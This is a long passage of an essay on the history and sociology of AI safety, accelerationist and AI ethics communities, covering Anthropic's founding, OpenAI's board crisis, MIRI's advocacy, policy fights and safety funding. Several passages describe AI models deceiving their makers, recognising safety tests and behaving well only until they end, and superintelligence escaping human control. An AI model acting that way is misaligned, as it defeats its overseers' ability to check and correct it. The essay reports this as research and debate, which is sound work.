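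The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that if AGI is three years away, there isn't time to build all these defences and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. His first answer was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. This pause would be far more drastic than the one proposed in the open letter of March 2023, but he would keep it for an emergency.

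### Sect, countermovement or return to the parent?

In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the Extropian mailing list writes that e/acc is really about "all the things we used to discuss" there. Verdon evidently feels some kinship with the Extropians, since his company, which he discussed on the podcast Bankless, is called Extropic. But in his founding notes he rejects transhumanism as too attached to the human form. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who want less growth or expect doom.

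E/acc is best described as a countermovement, the sociologists' word for a movement that organises against another. It is not a sect, because no faction left effective altruism to found it. The Extropians supplied many of its ideas, but by 2022 they were hardly an organisation that anyone could leave or rejoin. E/acc also doesn't require the sacrifices that hold Iannaccone's strict groups together. To join, a person only had to add "e/acc" to a username. A movement this easy to join can grow quickly, but many of its members probably never cared about its ideas on thermodynamics. That may be why Andreessen could adopt its slogans and leave out the post-humanism.

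### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

A better example of people changing sides came in April 2025, when the Epoch AI researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, in 2022. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that the company estimated its market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's entire wage bill.

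Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another critic thought the news all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to more capable AI. Epoch, which Besiroglu was leaving, wished the founders luck, and its director told other effective altruists that his own scepticism about AI risk had grown as he learned more. Some people in that discussion saw a betrayal, because they thought donors had paid for safety work and got the opposite, while others said Epoch had only ever promised good information.

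Epoch's work was useful to both sides, and measuring AI agents is technically similar to training them. A test of an agent might consist of a set of accounts to reconcile and a program that scores the result. The same test can train the agent to do accounts if it is run a million times with the score as a reward. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces of this kind, so its founders needed many of the skills they had used as forecasters.

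Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explained their reasons that October in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that somebody will build machines that can do every job, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it. They compare humanity to a stream that runs into a valley whatever anyone puts in its way. As evidence, they point out that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently at about the same time. Two men discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone went to the patent office on the same day. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigated farms, money, tax officials and cities laid out in grids.

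This is good evidence that inventions come soon after they become possible, but weaker evidence that their timing and order don't matter. The Spanish also had steel and guns, which the Aztecs did not, and that difference decided what happened when they met. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, as many safety researchers want, so their case for haste rests on the claim that full automation is desirable. They support this claim with promises of longer lives and great abundance, but they do not discuss the chance that people lose control.

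Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, which is also Buterin's premise. The safety researcher Jan Kulveit criticised the original essay more harshly, calling it an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things". He argued that a better-coordinated civilisation could steer technology, even if ours has mostly failed to.

The founders' interest in the subject came before any motive suggested by the size of the market. The bibliography *‘tech economics’ directory* lists a 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu of the arguments that automation could cause explosive growth.

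That review is one example of what accelerationists study. They mainly study how quickly AI could raise output and what limits it, such as shortages of computing power or energy, or tasks that machines still can't do. Mechanize works on training environments, and Extropic on chips that use random thermal noise in their calculations. The d/acc wing has the widest agenda, from detecting new viruses in wastewater to proving facts about private data without revealing them. Accelerationists outside that wing seldom study how a highly capable system might deceive its makers, and there is less reason to if you expect markets or evolution to weed out bad systems.

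### California's SB 1047

The first big political test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing one. Developers would have had to test these models for serious dangers before release, and would have been liable if they took too little care. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Andreessen's firm and OpenAI opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

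Opponents said the bill threatened open-source AI, since a developer who publishes a model cannot control what others do with it. This was a serious objection for accelerationists who see open models as a protection against concentrated power. Buterin disagreed that the bill threatened open models, because its cost thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's large open model, was probably exempt. He thought the bigger problem was that the thresholds would soon be out of date. Within months DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

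The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for risky decisions. His objection was closer to the AI ethics community's thinking than to e/acc's. The accelerationists got the result they wanted, but the veto doesn't show that they persuaded him.

### The government drops two words

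Accelerationists had more allies in Washington after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day. Three days later he signed another, calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in Smith, 2025). In February, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation at a summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) reports that Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation.

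The American AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, and worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies. When NIST first invited members, it listed "responsible AI" among the expertise it wanted. In March 2025 Wired reported that a revised members' agreement had dropped "responsible AI", "AI safety" and "AI fairness". According to Smith, the new text included a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

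Smith describes the change as the removal of three items from a list of expected skills. Biometric Update describes a considerably stronger instruction, telling partners to remove all references to those items from their objectives. Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the order against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

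The change treated safety and fairness research alike, much as Andreessen's list of enemies had, but its wording points to the Republican Party. The party's 2024 platform, as quoted by The National (2026), promised AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", and the agreement also uses the phrase "human flourishing". In July 2025 Trump signed a further order, which bars federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan slant. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. These are a political party's concerns, unrelated to Verdon's physics. Andreessen himself may have turned to Trump because of Biden's proposed tax on billionaires, the reason given in a New York Times report that the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites.

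Both sides engaged in boundary work. The administration called research on discrimination ideological, and researchers answered with an open letter defending what Tech Policy Press calls the scientific consensus on bias. The two sides also used "bias" differently. Auditors such as Buolamwini and Gebru meant that a system makes more mistakes about some people than others, which anyone with the right data can check. The administration mostly meant that a chatbot gives politically slanted answers.

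The effect on research is harder to determine. Axios (2025) reported planned job cuts at NIST in February 2025, and a former Commerce Department official told Axios that losing sight of what the most powerful models can do would matter more than the word "safety". In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot compare the consortium's work before and after the name change.

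In the new plans for NIST's consortium, both communities kept the parts of their agendas that officials could describe as measurement or security, but work on who bears the harm had no obvious place. One of the six task groups NIST lists will write templates for documenting datasets and models, much as Gebru and Mitchell had proposed. Another revives earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third has "bias" in its title, but it will study misinformation, leaks and faulty reasoning in tools for intelligence analysts, and NIST's description does not mention discrimination.

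### Sacks accuses Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, targeted Anthropic. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published a speech in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025) about a child who is afraid of shapes in the dark, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "true creatures". He also called himself a technology optimist and urged the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs and mental health as well as on misaligned systems.

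Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, usually at its rivals' expense. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic and the administration agreed on many things.

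Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a new California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts any company with revenue under $500 million a year. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down by 99 to 1. Amodei also listed the company's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and said he strongly agreed with Vance that policy should maximise AI's benefits and minimise its harms.

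The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to small competitors. The exemption is a weaker answer to the charge about motive, since a company that already publishes its safety procedures loses little when its large rivals have to do the same. But Sacks's motives are open to the same suspicion, because he came from an industry that gains from fewer rules.

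The quarrel also divided investors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) calls the dispute a growing rift in Silicon Valley. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, after he had left his government post (Fortune, 2026).

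## 2020 to 2025: safety researchers divide over building advanced AI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, the company that Sacks accused of fear-mongering. This split fits the sociologists' definition of a schism better than any other in the field, because one organisation divided and both parts still claimed its original purpose.

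Amodei and OpenAI parted politely in public. OpenAI (2020) announced that his new project would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

Amodei's reasons start with scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power and data. His group measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and expected it to hold for models that cost billions. At an early 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the finding. But he thought such an important technology needed unusual care. OpenAI had promised that care at its founding, and he felt its leaders weren't taking the promise seriously. The founders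 of Anthropic therefore accused OpenAI of betraying its founding identity.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, try to improve the world by selling useful products, while public-good companies do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. The memo appears in a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by To Vima. Pitchford and colleagues use the term "sect movement" for people who leave a parent group because it is too worldly. Amodei's split from OpenAI was a mild example, since his ideal company would still sell products.

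The same investigation also offers plenty of support for a rival explanation, personal ambition. Amodei felt that others took credit for his work, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were going to see Barack Obama without telling him. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied.

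Some of the quarrels were about both principle and personality. Around 2017, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

Amodei did have a voice, since he ran research and Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei answered that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Sani and Reicher's account needs a small adjustment, because people who are heard may also leave if they no longer trust the others to keep a bargain.

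Most of the personal details come from interviews that people at two rival companies gave years later, so they should be read with some caution. Ambition may explain much of the departure, but it explains less well what Anthropic did next, which included paying a team for about four years to do research that, according to Amodei, had no commercial value.

### Safety research on the most capable models

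Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the agenda that followed. MIRI had wanted to work out the theory first, because it expected only one chance to get a superintelligence right. Anthropic thought that researchers could learn little without experiments, and that many experiments needed the most capable, or "frontier", models.

Anthropic gave several reasons for building large models to study their safety. Some dangers, such as deliberate deception, may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods don't work on weak models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model helps train itself to follow written principles, so it must be able to interpret them. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of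 it. Renting access to another company's model is not enough, because some of this work involves examining the model's internal workings or changing how it learns.

Anthropic called one part of the agenda "a big, risky bet". Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, much as an engineer might take apart an unknown program. It is needed because a deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the models a company might train are deceptive, and that 95 per cent of honest models and 90 per cent of deceptive ones pass a safety test. The share of deceptive models among those that pass is

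0.09 / (0.09 + 0.855) = 9.5 per cent

so the test has told the company almost nothing. If an inspection of the network's insides let only 20 per cent of deceptive models through, the share would fall to 2.3 per cent.

The rest of the agenda included using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and rewarding a model for reasoning that people can follow instead of only for good results. Researchers would also study bad traits by training them into models too weak to do harm.

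Anthropic left open how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three scenarios: existing methods were nearly sufficient, success would take a great deal of work, or nobody could do it. In the third, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop building advanced AI. But it warned that this scenario might look like the first until very powerful systems existed, and it did not say what evidence would be enough.

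### Does a cautious company slow the race or speed it up?

Justen summarises the case for having a cautious company at the frontier, which is that it can do the research, set a standard that puts pressure on its rivals, and warn governments if something goes wrong. *The Checklist*, a plan from inside Anthropic, treats falling behind as a danger in itself, because it holds that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

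The best evidence of influence is Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. A model reaches one threshold if it could guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon, which would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. Amodei told the CFR audience that the other companies had followed within months. Several did adopt similar policies, though each company, including Anthropic, can change its own. The British government was also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

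In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's stated views, Matuschak complains that those views leave out incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, and Anthropic did not explain why it would resist that pressure or why its rivals would use its safety research.

The early record supports both sides. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. The delay probably cost it a lot of money. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Some early investors had understood that Anthropic would not release models ahead of its competitors, although some employees later said this had never been a formal commitment. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models.

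Critics also point out that Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a LessWrong post about strategy, held Amodei largely responsible for "the race conditions that Anthropic uses to justify their actions". Justen reports that some people, especially those close to Yudkowsky, call the company hypocritical for advancing the technology while talking so much about safety.

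A company could advance safety research but also shorten the time available for it, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the field needs 10 units of safety work before anybody builds a dangerous system, but does one unit a year and has only eight years. It will finish 8 units, which is too few. If a new company doubles the yearly work but brings the dangerous system forward by two years, the field completes 12 units, which is enough. If the company brings it forward by four years, the field completes 8, the same as before. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so people's answers depend heavily on how much they trust the company.

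### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

Trust was also the issue when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She rejected the explanation many people had assumed, that directors worried about safety had tried to stop a dangerous advance. Accelerationists blamed effective altruism for the firing.

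Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave a similar account in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled 52 pages of evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman told the same court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

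After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his firing for a committee of the new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI had commissioned the review, but Toner, who had no reason to help the company, gave the same main reason for the firing.

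However, trust and safety are hard to separate here. The board existed to make sure OpenAI developed AGI for everyone's benefit, and directors can't do that if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them. Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could not tell whether they worked. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports both her claim and OpenAI's denial. The dispute therefore seems to have been much more about who could oversee the company than about whether it should build AGI.

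After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board took Altman back within days. This outcome does not fit the theory of church schisms, in which the losers typically leave. While Altman was out, the remaining directors also talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. A merger would have reversed the 2020 schism, but Reuters reports that Sutskever was "not excited" by the idea.

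### The end of the superalignment team

Four months before the firing, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. In May 2024 both leaders resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune (2024)). He also said that his team had been "struggling for compute", although it had been promised a large share. Other researchers had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Not every exit was a protest, since OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune (2024)). By August, Kokotajlo estimated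 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left (Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*).

OpenAI kept other safety staff, including a team that tests its models for catastrophic risks, so Lawfare went too far in concluding that the company was apparently no longer taking such risks seriously. Still, Leike's complaint shows how an employer can change a research agenda without forbidding anything, since a project that needs a large model and thousands of chips stops when somebody else gets the chips.

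Most of the best-known people who left had lost confidence in OpenAI but went on to build advanced AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records that Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, also joined Anthropic and later left for a start-up called Thinking Machines.

### MIRI turns to advocacy

MIRI concluded instead that nobody should be building such systems. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would prioritize policy and public communication over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and set up a team to study how such an agreement could work.

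After years of keeping most of its results private, MIRI sought the largest audience it could find. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, its separation from society fell while its antagonism towards the AI industry rose, which illustrates why they measured the components of tension separately.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it, and that training rewards good behaviour without determining what the system ends up wanting. Their main analogy is human evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who invented contraception. They think a superintelligence would likewise have aims that its makers did not choose, and that almost none of those aims would require keeping people alive. They also argue that developers would have only one try, because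 a mistake would kill the people who could correct it.

Amodei accepts the first step of the argument but disagrees about what follows from it. He told the CFR audience that "we grow them more than we build them", and that nobody can be sure what a model will do.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the book came from people who take the danger seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found it disappointing and thought it leaned too heavily on evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and treated any misalignment as if it were catastrophic. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it when it fails. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument still depended on a sudden takeoff, which the book did little to defend.

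A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, who sympathised with the book's aims, listed the points at which informed people stop agreeing with MIRI:

- Developers might be able to stop at a level of ability where systems still accept correction.
- Takeoff may be gradual enough to learn from failures.
- An AI would need only a trace of kindness to leave humanity the solar system, and it would be odd if it had none at all.
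- Whatever replaced people might itself have moral value.

The commenter knew MIRI's replies but was no more than 75 per cent confident in its position on any of these four points. If MIRI's conclusion required it to be right about all four, and each was an independent question with a 75 per cent chance of MIRI being right, the chance of it being right about all of them would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the questions are surely related and the conclusion may not need all of them. But it shows how somebody can reject the book's near-certainty and still think the risk is appalling.

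### Camp A and Camp B

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark (2025), used the statement to sort the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A, as he described it, wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically think someone will build superintelligence whatever happens, so it had better be their own company or country. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

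Members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark says that he offered the 2025 statement to the head of every American frontier company and that none signed. He adds that working for such a company does not settle which camp a person is in. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark he would have signed but feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that anyone at the company could sign safely, and that as far as he knew nobody had suffered for supporting SB 1047.

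The same OpenAI employee did not sign because he thought nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to ban it, and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy, which would be worse for safety. Tegmark had anticipated the first point, arguing that countries usually agree they want a ban before experts settle the wording. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, accepted the demand for scientific agreement but not the demand for public support, because many good policies have been unpopular.

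Several people objected to the division itself. One commenter agreed partly with each camp, wanting strong international coordination but also safety research in case it failed, and thinking that a fairly responsible company should not stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaces the camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. A person can work on one and support the other. The post warns that asking people to choose a side will push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to colleagues who care mainly about status.

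Tegmark's defenders answered that the two groups want incompatible things and that a shared label had hidden this. They have a point about policy, since a company can't both stop building advanced AI and continue. But the label "Camp A" combines a prediction that superintelligence is inevitable, a strategy, and a preference for voluntary rules, which don't always go together. Anthropic, for example, builds frontier models but supported SB 53, a California law regulating them.

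A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a rough check. One critic had complained there that most of effective altruism belonged to Camp A. The poll's 39 respondents answered as follows:

| Preferred policy | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe American laboratory | 5% |

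Sixty per cent of the poll's respondents wanted a ban or some kind of pause, and about two people wanted to accelerate. The most popular single option was other regulation, which fits neither camp neatly. But respondents chose whether to take part, and the critic replied that they included no large donors and nobody from the movement's main funder or its leading organisations. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary forum users think and doesn't show what the people with the most power think.

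As of 2025, members of this loose movement disagreed about whether it was still one movement, but this was not a schism in the strict sense because no organisation had divided over the statement. Sani and Reicher would expect a split to become more likely as members decide that the other side has betrayed what "safety" means, and some Camp B writers had already decided this.

### Two research agendas

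The two strategies require different research. If companies keep building advanced AI, researchers urgently need to learn what dangerous things current models can do, whether the models' good behaviour is genuine, and how to supervise them when their supervisors lack the knowledge to check their work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Much of this work requires access to frontier models, so it favours people who work for the companies or have their permission.

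Researchers who want to stop the development of advanced AI urgently need to work out what a treaty should forbid, how each country could check that the others were obeying, and where the chips are. None of this requires access to a frontier model, so people outside AI companies can do it. They also need evidence that would persuade a sceptical government, and some of that would have to come from people testing the models.

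Limits on computing power show the difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so eight chips would need

2 × 10²⁵ / (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 200 years. That seems very safe. But Amodei told the CFR audience that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year as methods improve. If the computing needed fell at the same rate, the 200 years would shrink to about nine months after four years (200 / 4⁴). The limit would fail unless governments kept lowering it or research on better methods also stopped, and the book proposes making it illegal to publish such research.

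A ban of that kind would also affect Camp A's safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made chatbots better behaved and much easier to sell. Safety researchers have argued for years over whether it was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. Anyone enforcing a ban would have to decide that question, both for this method and for every new one that makes a model safer and more useful.

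## 2015 to 2026: who paid for which research

Concern about AI risk came before most of the funding for AI safety. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before anybody offered much money to study it, and Karnofsky was a critic before he was a funder. But researchers need salaries and computers, so a community's agenda may still come to follow its funders more than its beliefs. Funding could determine which parts of the field grew, who entered it and what researchers felt free to say.

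### AI safety depends heavily on one funder

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a large sum for such a small field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts only work on risks from advanced AI, cites estimates that such work received about $9 million in total in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019.

Much of the money since then has come from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed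 $352 million in August alone.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main donors, with figures that are often guesses from public information:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
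| OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | $50M or more |

Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of the total for 2025 and 56 per cent for 2026. Both figures are rough because some funders give to one another, and the list counts that money twice. The list also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, more than all the listed donors together gave in 2025.

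Company spending is harder to estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts it at about $32 million a year for four companies ($19 million to $54 million), based on the estimated size of their safety teams and the cost of employing them. By comparison, the three main funds gave about $80 million in 2023. The company estimate probably leaves out much of the spending on computing, and the companies have grown enormously since. Anthropic's spending is no easier to estimate. When Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new charitable fund in October 2026, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that safety and interpretability research would stay inside the company because such work also has "for-profit value".

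### How a list of topics sets an agenda

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its old name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face a high bar. Applicants with a choice were to avoid those three and ideally pick a favourite.

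The starred areas included finding inputs that make a model misbehave despite its training, testing whether safeguards hold when an AI works against them, and studying whether a model only pretends to accept its training. Two of the three daggers marked conceptual work on what the risks are and the search for entirely new ways to align a superintelligence, both close to what MIRI had called deconfusion. The call therefore favoured experiments on existing language models, which suited researchers trained in machine learning much better than those in MIRI's tradition.

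Staff could also ask applicants to connect a project to one of two scenarios that worried the funder. In the first, AI agents of about human ability develop goals of their own. In the second, AI goes far beyond human ability and today's safety methods stop working. Someone who found both scenarios implausible could still apply, but only with a project that people who took the scenarios seriously would also want.

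The call describes its list as biased towards areas "that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". That bias could persist because grants produce experts in the familiar topics, and those experts may advise on the next list.

Coefficient has since become more active. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, describes staff who identify a gap in the field, look for a founder and help to start the organisation. The staff closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. The largest grant from this work so far, $160 million, is four times the budget of the whole 2025 call. It funds Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety.

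This is certainly influence, but it is odd to attribute it to money rather than belief, since the staff choose these topics because they think they are important. Their opinions also change before their spending does. The staff concede in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they were slow to act on their view that better AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and that they were "playing catch-up".

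### What happened when FTX collapsed

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX offers something like a natural experiment, because its money vanished for reasons unrelated to research. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism and paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments across many subjects, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the AI safety part at about $32 million by August. That part included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $250,000 for a survey by AI Impacts on when AI will outperform people.

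FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. Awesome Capital's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes university researchers who never got the money they were promised, and others who tried to repay grants before a court could order them to.

There is little sign that the problems studied changed, though nobody seems to have tracked each grantee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported Ought and AI Impacts, giving AI Impacts $341,000 in 2023. That fund gave about $30 million to AI safety that year, almost as much as the Future Fund had given in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies between the start of 2023 and later that year, when it was written.

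The donors who remained after FTX's collapse held much the same beliefs as the one the field lost, so the episode shows only that the field could survive losing one rich donor who held them. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, and ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and changed research plans for unrelated reasons. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, which already had the money and continued with its agenda.

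### Foundations, companies and government pay for AI ethics

AI ethics has no funder as dominant as Coefficient. The field's largest pledge came in October 2025, when ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, committed $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

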